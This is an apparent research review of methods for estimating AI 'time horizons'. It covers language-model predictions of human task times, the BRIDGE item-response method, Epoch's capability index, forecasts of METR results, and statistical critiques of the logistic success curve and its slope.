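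This is much higher than Anthropic's 0.46, but GPT-5 could read the code that the job had required, and METR compared its predictions with people's estimates, not recorded times. GPT-5's predictions were again mostly too high. METR suggests several reasons, including that staff are faster than a generic engineer at the work they specialise in, and that GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful when the user had given up. A benchmark usually offers a task description and sometimes a reference solution, so predictions for its tasks probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

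### Stable answers that may still be wrong

Rewording the question changes the predictions very little. When Anthropic described the imaginary worker in different ways, the logarithms of Claude's answers had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of how well AI agents judge and control their working time, found that replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the average estimate by about 3%. Asking repeatedly therefore doesn't average out a model's errors, because the model makes nearly the same error on a task each time.

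Agreement between different models can be equally misleading. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol how long a skilled person would take to rebuild LuaJIT, a fast system for running programs written in Lua. The models answered 240,000 and 250,000 minutes, or about two working years. Independent estimates of such a large job are unlikely to be that close. The models sometimes named the person who had originally done the work, so they may have been recalling the project's history instead of estimating the task they were given. Someone with a finished copy and its documentation might need far less time than the original developer did.

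### How the errors affect horizons and trends

A constant overestimate lengthens every horizon but leaves the trend alone, whereas a squeezed range distorts the trend too. Suppose the predicted time depends on the true time t as

t_pred = A · t^γ

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call γ the compression exponent. At γ = 1 the predictions are proportional to the true times, and at γ = 0 they are all the same. The next table compares a constant error with a compression exponent of one half.

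| True human time | Every prediction doubled | Squeezed range (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 16 hours | 32 hours | 8 hours |

An AI horizon that grows from 15 minutes to 16 hours doubles six times. With the squeezed times, it appears to double only three times, so a true doubling time of six months appears to be twelve. In general, the apparent doubling time is the true one divided by γ. The slope is also divided by γ, because success falls by the same amount over a smaller range of predicted lengths. A true slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes 1.2, which puts the 80% horizon too close to the 50% horizon.

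Sensible guessing also produces the pattern in Anthropic's tickets, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean this has happened. If a title doesn't show whether a job takes one hour or four, the best guess for both is about two. The short jobs then look overestimated and the long ones underestimated. But jobs predicted at two hours do take about two hours on average, so an AI model that completes half of them has a horizon of about two hours, and the trend is right.

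A formula can separate the two cases if true and predicted times both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale and AI success depends only on the true time:

apparent doubling time = true doubling time × r · s_true / s_pred

Here r is the correlation between the logarithms of the true and predicted times, and s_true and s_pred are the standard deviations of those logarithms. With Claude's correlation of 0.46, the estimated trend is correct if the predictions are 46% as spread out as the true times. Progress looks half as fast as it is if they are 23% as spread out, and more than twice as fast if they are as spread out as the true times. An inaccurate model whose predictions cover a realistic range will therefore exaggerate the trend, and telling it to use the full range could increase the error.

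Compression measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models to predict their own running times. In a preliminary study, where every task involved rebuilding a program, the exponents were 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. Later models had exponents between 0.89 and 1.12 on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. These were not predictions of human times, and the models differed as well as the tasks. Still, it should be easier to tell an exam question from a research project than to tell two programming jobs apart. Compression is therefore likely to be worst within a single benchmark, and a study like the WeirdML one needs the differences between tasks in the same benchmark.

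### Whether difficulty leaks into the estimate

A language model's prediction of human time might partly reflect how hard the task seems. If the model predicts longer times for tasks that AI models tend to fail, predicted time will correlate with AI success even where human time does not. A good fit of the logistic curve would then be circular, because the predicted times would already reflect how hard the tasks are for AI.

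Models' difficulty ratings seem to track their own failures too weakly for this effect to be large. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), more than 20 models rated exam questions whose difficulty had been measured on real students. A model rated a question it had answered wrongly as harder than one it had answered correctly only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for GPT-5 was 67%, so the effect may grow as models improve. The models' ratings also agreed more closely with each other than with the students' results, which is another reason not to treat agreement between models as accuracy.

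A language model's time predictions may be influenced more easily by how difficult a task is for people than by how difficult it is for models. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that simple linear methods could recover human difficulty ratings from the internal activity of 60 models much better than they could recover ratings derived from language models. Hard tasks are not always long, so a model that confuses difficulty with length would predict too long a time for a short puzzle that most people fail.

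The WeirdML prompt revealed AI performance more directly. Its sample programs showed which scores AI models had reached, and it listed the score ranges for which it had no example. A predicting model could infer that a score was hard for AI models and raise its estimate of the human time. The predictions can't have followed difficulty for AI models completely, because the curves for the different thresholds would then have coincided. Repeating the predictions without the sample programs would show how much the programs affect the estimates.

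In Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of January 2026, Claude judged both whether a conversation had succeeded and how long the work would have taken a person. Success fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours for tasks sent through the company's API and at about 19 hours on its chat website. METR's estimate for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was two hours. Anthropic points out that users choose tasks they expect to work and can break them into steps. But if Claude misreads a conversation, it may misjudge both the success and the human time, and a larger sample would not remove that error.

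METR's timed tasks would allow a direct test for leaks. If there are none, then among tasks with the same human baseline time, a model should not predict longer times for those that AI models fail than for those they complete.

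## Human times inferred from how AI models perform

Another way to estimate human time is to look only at which AI models have solved a task, rather than have a language model predict the time from the task's description. Tasks that only the strongest models solve probably take people longer than tasks that weak models also solve. *BRIDGE*, a method that Fengyuan Liu, Jay Gala and colleagues introduced in February 2026, uses METR's timed tasks as reference points to turn this pattern into estimates in minutes.

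### From successes and failures to minutes

The researchers collected results on METR's original 170 tasks and on four other benchmarks. Two of these, SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, include some information about human times. The other two are GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations, and MLE-bench, in which AI models enter past machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. The researchers recorded a single success or failure for each pair of AI model and task. METR had run each model several times per task, so they counted a success if at least half the runs succeeded.

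They then fitted a two-parameter item response model, in which the chance that AI model j solves task i is

p = σ(a_i(θ_j − b_i))

Here θ_j is the model's ability and b_i is the task's latent difficulty, which comes only from the pattern of AI successes and failures. The discrimination, a_i, sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When a model's ability exceeds a task's difficulty by half a unit, its chance of solving the task is 88% at a discrimination of 3.92, the figure for METR's tasks, and 63% at 1.10, the figure for GDPval.

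The next step is to draw a straight line through METR's tasks:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by 2.26, so a task that takes ten times as long is about 2.8 units harder. To estimate the human time for an untimed task, the researchers put its latent difficulty into the equation. To get an AI model's 50% horizon, they put in the model's ability instead, because a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks whose difficulty equals its ability.

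An R² of 0.81 still allows large errors on individual tasks, because METR's tasks range from a second to more than a day. If their lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one second and 16 hours, the line's estimates for 80% of tasks fall within about a factor of six of the listed time. METR estimates that 80% of experts' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. Noise in METR's human times accounts for part of the line's larger error, but for a single task, asking an expert is probably at least as good.

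### How well the predicted times match

On SWE-bench Verified, the median predicted time rises from each time band to the next, and the predictions match the bands much better than language models' estimates do. They are also more accurate than a simpler method based on the share of AI models that solve each task. But the match is suspiciously close, because the bands estimate times for engineers who already know the code, while METR's times are for newcomers. Accurate predictions on METR's scale should therefore be well above the bands. The predictions may be too low because AI models find these fixes easier than METR tasks of the same length, perhaps because the projects are public and the models have seen their code.

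On Cybench, the predictions have an R² of 0.45 against first-solve times, and 92.3% of them are between half and twice the recorded time. Together, these figures imply that the tasks in the comparison differ little in length. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, guessing the typical first-solve time for every task would put about 81% of the guesses within a factor of two of the recorded time, so most of the 92.3% comes from getting the typical time right. Even the typical time is hard to interpret, because a first solve is a winning team's time and METR's scale is for one newcomer.

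The full Cybench benchmark has a far wider range of first-solve times than the comparison, partly because the researchers left out every task that no AI model solved. They had a good statistical reason, since the results would look the same whether such a task was slightly too hard for the best models or hopelessly hard for all of them. But leaving these tasks out removes the hardest ones from the test, and it means that BRIDGE can't estimate the length of tasks that are too hard for current models. The sample is also small, since the percentage fits 12 of 13 tasks, 24 of 26 or 36 of 39.

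MLE-bench has no human times to compare with. The researchers split each contest into three tasks: submitting a valid entry, scoring above the median and winning a medal. The predicted human times increase in that order, and most medal tasks fall between 4 and 64 hours. The researchers take this as a sign that the method works, but the predicted times would rise even if difficulty for AI had nothing to do with human time. An entry that wins a medal is also valid and normally above the median, so success rates have to fall from one threshold to the next.

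For GDPval, the most common predictions are 4 to 15 minutes, which seems short for tasks that experienced professionals designed to reflect their own work. One likely reason is lenient grading, which makes tasks look easier and therefore shorter. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded each answer from 1 to 5 without seeing an expert's version. The researchers counted a 4 as a success, although the grading instructions describe a 4 as only "close to meeting the requirements".

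The straight line is also least reliable for tasks of this length. Nguyen and Fithian found that AI difficulty barely changes as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, so a task with a difficulty in this region could take a human almost any time in that 15-fold range. The most common predictions for SWE-bench Verified, 4 to 15 minutes, fall within it.

### Few AI models connect the benchmarks

An item response model can place two benchmarks on one scale only if some AI models have attempted both, or if a third benchmark shares models with each. In the BRIDGE data, 14 AI models attempted METR's tasks, none newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six of them also attempted SWE-bench Verified, one (GPT-4o) attempted Cybench, and none attempted GDPval or MLE-bench. The times for GDPval and MLE-bench therefore depend mainly on models that they share with SWE-bench Verified. If the fit places SWE-bench Verified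 one unit too low, it will tend to place these two too low as well, making their tasks look less than half as long as they are.

The researchers tested how much missing results matter by deleting more results at random. After they removed 70% of the results, the ranking of tasks by difficulty still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. This suggests that the ranking holds up well when gaps are random, but the real gaps are whole benchmarks that a model never attempted. Random deletion doesn't show whether results from the few models that connect the benchmarks put each benchmark at the right level of difficulty.

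Nine AI models attempted Cybench, so each task's difficulty is estimated from at most nine successes and failures. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated test results under 18,000 conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. They found that the estimation tools that can handle large benchmarks may give unreliable results for individual tasks and unreliable rankings of AI models when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread.

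At 80% reliability, BRIDGE ranks OpenAI's o3 below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which looks wrong. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) gives METR's 80% horizons as 30 minutes for o3 and under three minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The software around the models may explain BRIDGE's ranking. The BRIDGE researchers ran o3 themselves with a basic agent but took the Claude 3.5 Sonnet results from METR and public leaderboards.

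### Why matching METR's trend is weak confirmation

BRIDGE gives a doubling time of about six months, close to the roughly seven months in METR's original study. The paper presents this as "independent validation" of METR's result. But its argument for a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time already uses METR's trend:

1. AI capability grows exponentially, so ability, which is on a logarithmic scale, rises at a steady rate.
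2. METR found that time horizons grow exponentially, so the logarithm of the horizon also rises at a steady rate.
3. Ability and the logarithm of the horizon therefore rise in proportion to each other, and so must difficulty and the logarithm of human time, because difficulty is on the same scale as ability.

The argument is only partly circular, because the fit to METR's tasks supports the straight line without using any dates. But given that line, a steady rise in ability always produces exponential growth in the horizon. The rate of growth also depends on the line's slope, which comes from METR's human times. BRIDGE adds evidence that newer AI models kept improving on other benchmarks at about the pace expected from METR's trend, but it doesn't confirm that the inferred human times are right.

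Nguyen and Fithian's results show that ability alone can easily reproduce METR's trend. They estimated each AI model's ability and converted it into minutes using a formula with two constants chosen to fit METR's horizons. The converted abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own curve did.

The direction of BRIDGE's regression also affects the trend. BRIDGE predicts human time from difficulty, whereas METR's curves predict success from human time. Because difficulty and human time are imperfectly correlated, predicting difficulty from human time would give a different line. BRIDGE's line makes horizons grow only 81% as fast, in doublings, as that line would, so the doubling time is six months instead of about 4.9.

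The same effect pulls the horizons of strong models towards the average length of METR's tasks. BRIDGE puts the best model of late 2025 at roughly two hours and ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first. Donahue lists METR's own figure for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4.9 hours, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.7. Suppose METR's tasks average four minutes on a logarithmic scale, which is plausible because 66 of the 170 take 30 seconds or less. Then 4.9 hours is 6.2 doublings above the average, and shrinking that distance to 81% gives a little over two hours. The direction of the regression could explain nearly all of the gap between BRIDGE's estimate and METR's.

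Inferred times also make AI models look more consistent than they are. Tasks that take humans the same time differ in how hard they are for AI, which is one reason success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. BRIDGE assigns longer times to the harder ones and shorter times to the easier ones, so success falls more steeply. Its 80% horizon for the best models is about 40 minutes, a third of the 50% horizon, whereas METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 is a sixth of the 50% horizon.

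### How BRIDGE hides differences between fields

BRIDGE assumes that the line from METR's software tasks also holds in other fields. It wouldn't hold if AI models were unusually weak at, say, preparing tax returns. Many models would then fail to prepare a return that takes an accountant 20 minutes. BRIDGE would give that return the same difficulty, and therefore the same human time, as a software task that the same models fail equally often.

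In the example below, software horizons quadruple with each new AI model, while tax horizons only double.

| AI model | True software horizon | True tax horizon | Tax horizon according to BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Middle | 1 hour | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| Newest | 4 hours | 40 minutes | 4 hours |

The middle model solves half of the 20-minute tax returns and half of the one-hour software tasks. BRIDGE therefore lists those tax returns at one hour, three times their true length, and the 40-minute returns at four hours, six times their true length. These estimates hide the newest model's sixfold weakness at tax and the slower progress on tax. If the models are released a year apart, the true doubling time for tax is twelve months, but BRIDGE gives six, the same as for software.

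The paper gives each AI model a single ability, and the 50% horizon depends only on that ability, so a model's 50% horizon has to be the same in every field. It reports that leading models reach 50% success at about 1.4 to 2.5 hours across its benchmarks, but this narrow range is weak evidence that AI is equally good at all of them. The 80% horizons vary somewhat more, from 20 minutes on GDPval to 1.1 hours on MLE-bench, because tasks also differ in discrimination.

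Timing accountants on some of the tax returns would reveal the error, because the predicted times would be consistently too long. Adding AI results would not help if every model had the same weakness. If only some models were weak at tax, their scores would be lower than predicted, and a researcher could at least see that a single ability doesn't fit the data.

### Converting an overall capability score into a horizon

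Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses nearly the same equation as BRIDGE, but it gives a difficulty and a slope to each benchmark rather than each task, and it does not estimate times for individual tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Each model needs scores on at least four benchmarks, which can differ from model to model.

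To convert capability into time, they took the AI models that METR had also measured and fitted a line to about 60% of them. On the remaining 40%, the line predicted the logarithm of METR's horizon with an R² of 0.85. In minutes, the formula is

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is the model's capability. The table applies it to seven models and compares the results with METR's revised horizons, as Donahue lists them. Ho and colleagues had fitted the formula to METR's earlier figures.

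| AI model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 100 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 120 minutes |
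| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 203 minutes |

The formula works well for the OpenAI models but gives horizons that are too short for the Claude models. This fits another finding by Ho and colleagues, that several Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A single capability score averages over these differences, while METR's horizon mostly measures software work.

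Some evidence supports using a single score. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 15 benchmarks. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated at least as strongly as benchmarks from the same category. But newer AI models tend to be better at almost everything, which produces high correlations even if models released at the same time have quite different strengths.

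Single benchmarks usually predicted METR's horizons less accurately than the index did. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks shared too few AI models with METR to test, and the median R² of the other 18 was 0.62. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than using the average for every model, even though its tasks are among the most similar to METR's. With so few models, both extremes could be due to chance.

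Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the leading models rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They say this corresponds to a doubling time of around five months, but their formula gives about four months, which is also the result in a footnote to the paper. The confidence interval corresponds to doubling times of 3.4 to 5.0 months.

These are predictions of METR's software horizon, whatever benchmarks go into the index. A high score in mathematics may raise the predicted horizon, but it doesn't produce a horizon for mathematics. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, but explains that its method scales them all to the level of the general index. These indexes can therefore show that one model is better at mathematics than expected from its general score, but not that AI models as a group are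 weaker at mathematics than at software.

### Predicting METR's results in advance

In February 2026 a forecaster tried to predict METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, using a version of Epoch's index extended with four newer benchmarks. The forecaster related capability scores from this index to METR's horizons for eight recent models. The two new models had only three or four published scores each and shared only one benchmark, on which GPT-5.3 Codex scored 65% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63%. The forecast still gave Claude Opus 4.6 a far longer horizon, mainly because it scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that ranked as the hardest benchmark in the index.

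Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also scored very well on ARC-AGI-2. Adding this one model lowered the index's difficulty estimate for ARC-AGI-2 and raised it for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with a predicted time horizon of 11 hours.

METR's measurements put the models in a different order. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours and GPT-5.3 Codex had one of 5.8 hours, while Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 6.4 hours. The new data had moved the forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 in the wrong direction.

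Small errors in estimated capability have large effects on such forecasts. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a twofold difference in horizon by their formula. An error of this size is easy to make when a new model has only a few scores or a new benchmark has results from only a few models.

A later forecast came much closer. In April 2026, before METR had published a figure for Claude Mythos Preview, Donahue used 14 recent models to predict a horizon of about 16 hours. METR's result in May was 17.4 hours, according to Metavert. But the confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55.1 hours, and METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Donahue had also fitted six curves to a larger set of 19 models. Their predictions ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours, and all but the lowest fall inside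 METR's interval.

The prediction also depended on who reported the benchmark scores. Donahue used the AI companies' own results, which put models 6 to 11 points higher on the capability scale than outside testers' results. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every nine points on this scale. Using companies' scores for some models and outside scores for others could therefore change a predicted horizon by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3.

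## Tests of the logistic curve on tasks with timed humans

Most methods for inferring a time horizon reuse the logistic curve, its slope or the linear relationship between difficulty and human time from METR's software tasks. Those tasks are the best place to test these assumptions, because people completed most of them under timed conditions, their lengths run from a second to 30 hours, and METR has the result of every AI attempt. An assumption that fails on them is unlikely to hold on a benchmark with guessed human times and only one overall score.

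In March 2026 Alexander Barry refitted this data for METR with eleven alternatives to the usual logistic fit. For recent AI models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 changed most because its horizon was closest to the longest tasks in the suite, where there is little data to constrain the curve.

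### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

A few failures on very easy tasks can make the fitted slope too shallow, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds as much log loss as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%.

Barry showed the effect by changing every failure of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success and fitting the curve again. The 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The 50% horizon is hard to defend as a measure of ability here, because it fell even though the edited results were strictly better than the real ones. No other AI model's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test.

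Some of Barry's alternatives address the problem directly. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, on the reasoning that even people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Others use a curve that falls more gradually across the easy tasks, or minimise squared errors so that a single surprising failure counts for less. Several predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the ordinary logistic curve did, so the data give little reason to prefer one over another.

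Thomas Kwa had already acknowledged a related weakness in a January 2026 note for METR. A curve with two parameters can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Kwa recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with a large enough benchmark. METR hadn't used one partly because it had too few tasks to fit many more parameters and its calculations already involve about 300,000 logistic fits.

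*How to game the METR plot* criticises the logistic fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours but on none of the tasks of two to four hours, of which there were only six. The fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. A METR employee, speaking personally in the comments, replied that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend. The choice of curve therefore affects the trend across models much less than it affects a single model's horizon.

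The choice of tasks affects the horizon at least as much as the choice of curve. When Barry removed the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, about 15% of the suite, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few RE-Bench problems on which it did far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop is just an example of how much a handful of tasks can move a horizon. He considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. METR's published confidence intervals account for this uncertainty and are wide enough to contain the results of most of his alternative curves.

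### A constant failure rate

A different kind of curve comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an AI model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human minutes. One reason to expect this is that a long task resembles a chain of short steps, any of which can end the attempt. The chance of success is then

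p = 2^(−t/h)

so the 50% horizon h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. This is the same curve as for Tesla's disengagements, with an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon. On METR's tasks, Kwa and colleagues found a ratio between a quarter and a sixth.

Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, which one can write as

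p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A falling rate might mean that a model that survives the early part of a task has understood it. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a falling rate, even if the rate were constant within each task, because the attempts that survive longest are mostly on the easy ones.

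The table compares the three curves for an AI model with a 50% horizon of one hour, using a slope of 0.6 per doubling for the logistic curve and k = 0.6 for the Weibull.

| | Constant failure rate | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 18 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 6% | 23% | 20% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 0.002% | 8% | 3% |

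The logistic and Weibull curves are close in the middle but far apart at the ends. The logistic fits METR's data slightly better, but Ord leans towards thinking the Weibull is more plausible before looking at the data. In one of his examples, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's, and he concludes that nobody knows how long 99% horizons are.

METR doesn't report 99% time horizons. Kwa estimates in a note for METR that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

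Outside METR's suite, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares an exponential curve with METR's logistic on mathematical programming problems. AI models ranked in much the same order under both curves, with horizons of similar magnitude. That is reassuring for scores near 50%. For high scores, the shape of the curve matters as well as the slope. If a model scores 95% on ten-minute tasks, its horizon is a little over two hours with a constant failure rate, five hours with the logistic curve and almost 13 hours with the Weibull.

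### One slope for every AI model

Barry tried pulling the AI models' separate slopes towards their average, and predictions for unseen tasks kept improving the harder he pulled. Pulling all the way gives every model the same slope. He tested this common slope by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to a model's other results, and predicting how the model would do on the missing family. The common slope predicted better than any other method he tried, on both of his measures of error. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that it predicts better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

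AI models may still differ in slope, but with some 230 tasks, an estimate for one model is so noisy that using it adds more error than ignoring any real differences. Those differences can't be very large. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an essay on why success should follow a logistic curve, lists slopes for 14 models in METR's original study. They run from 0.49 to 0.78 per doubling of task length and average 0.60, although the models' horizons range from two seconds to about an hour. A researcher who has only an overall score for a new model on METR's tasks can therefore use the slope from older models with some confidence.

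The essay's explanation also shows why the slope might not carry over to another field. Suppose an AI model draws n random numbers, a task draws m, and the model succeeds if it has the highest number. Each of the n + m numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance of success is n/(n + m). Stronger models draw more numbers, and so do longer tasks, because they have more chances to include a very hard step. If m is proportional to the human time t, the chance of success is a logistic curve in log t, with a slope of 1 per natural-log unit, or 0.69 per doubling.

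Now suppose that m grows as t^c. The formula becomes

p = σ(c(log h − log t))

and the slope is c for every AI model, weak or strong. The value of c depends on how quickly the hardest step gets harder as tasks get longer, which is a property of the tasks. Contest problems could easily differ from software projects in this respect. The slope of about 1.4 per doubling that METR's footnote implies for LiveCodeBench corresponds to c = 2, meaning that a problem twice as long draws four times as many numbers.

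Barry's test can't detect such differences, because every family he left out came from the same suite and had its human times set the same way. METR's slope also partly reflects the accuracy of METR's timing. The slope may not apply to every kind of solver even on these tasks, since the essay's slope for people is only 0.39 per doubling.

### What noise in the human times does

Random errors in task lengths flatten the fitted curve more when the tasks span a narrower range of lengths. In ordinary regression, the errors multiply the slope by V/(V + E), where V is the variance of the true lengths on a logarithmic scale and E is the variance of the errors, and this is a fair approximation for the logistic curve too. If every length were an expert's estimate with the typical error Barry measured, the fitted slope would be about 90% of the true slope for tasks spread evenly on that scale between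 one second and 16 hours, the range of METR's suite. For tasks spread between 10 and 40 minutes, it would be only about 13%.

Noise also lengthens the 50% horizon for the strongest AI models, because the longest listed times tend to be overestimates and the shallower curve moves the 50% point towards lengths at which the suite has few or no tasks. The 80% horizon tends to be too short.

Barry estimated the size of the effect with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which adds more errors to the data because the unknown ones already there can't be removed. He created 200 versions of the data at each of several levels of extra noise, calculated the horizons, and fitted a curve to how they changed. He then extended the curve back to the point where there would be no noise at all. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with the uncorrected horizons calculated from the percentage changes he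 reports.

| Success curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 1.2 hours |

The corrected horizons agree much better than the uncorrected ones. The common slope needs little correction, probably because it is fitted to the results of all the models, so noise in the longest tasks barely tilts the curve for Claude Opus 4.6.

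For METR's usual logistic curve, Barry estimates the reduction at 25–40%, depending on whether the public tasks are included. He warns against relying on these figures. When he added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%, and he can't rule out a true correction anywhere between zero and 60%. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, noise made little difference to the 50% horizon.

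### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

All the logistic fits so far assume that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. Using METR's 228 tasks and results for 26 AI models, they replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f, which can only rise or stay level:

log-odds of success = ability − β · f(log₂ t)

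The same function f converts human time to difficulty for all the AI models. METR had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one for each model, and these didn't predict better than the logistic.

The shared curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat region, a small gain in ability moves an AI model's horizon across a wide range of human times. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

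Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve and a more elaborate version on task families they had left out of the fit. Both beat the common-slope logistic on all 12 measures they used. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

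Many benchmarks in METR's cross-domain study consist mainly of tasks in this range. Before METR's adjustment for failure, the Mock AIME questions take 5 to 24 minutes, and LiveCodeBench's easy and medium problems typically take 8 and 20 minutes respectively. Suppose two AI models score 46% and 54% on a benchmark of ten-minute tasks. With METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling, their horizons are 8 and 12 minutes. If the real slope in this range is 0.1, the horizons are about 3 and 30 minutes. The second pair would be correct under the definition of a time horizon, but the first better reflects how little the models differ.

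Other benchmarks may not have the same flat stretch. METR's suite may happen to contain unusually hard tasks of a few minutes, or unusually easy ones of half an hour. LiveCodeBench seems to have a much steeper slope than METR's tasks, even though its typical times fall largely within the flat range. This suggests that the flat stretch comes from METR's selection of tasks rather than from those task lengths in general.

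The same problem could recur with tasks longer than the current ones, which Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect will continue the straight line. If difficulty levels off again beyond 30 hours, horizons will rise sharply with little change in ability, and if it rises more steeply, they will seem to stall.

### Why the doubling time hardly moves

These problems affect individual horizons more than the long-run trend. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation, including for tasks with few successful attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10%.

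The individual horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as Barry's figure for the spread between attempts would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.2, close to ErnestScribbler's 2.3. In the note for METR, Kwa says that using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer, and that this choice matters nearly as much as whether to count failed attempts. He says consistency matters more than which convention METR picks.

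Counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, depending on the model, but barely changes the trend. If the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest's by 47%, the gap between them would grow by a fifth of a doubling. That gap, from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, is more than 14 doublings, so the doubling time would change by only 1–2%.

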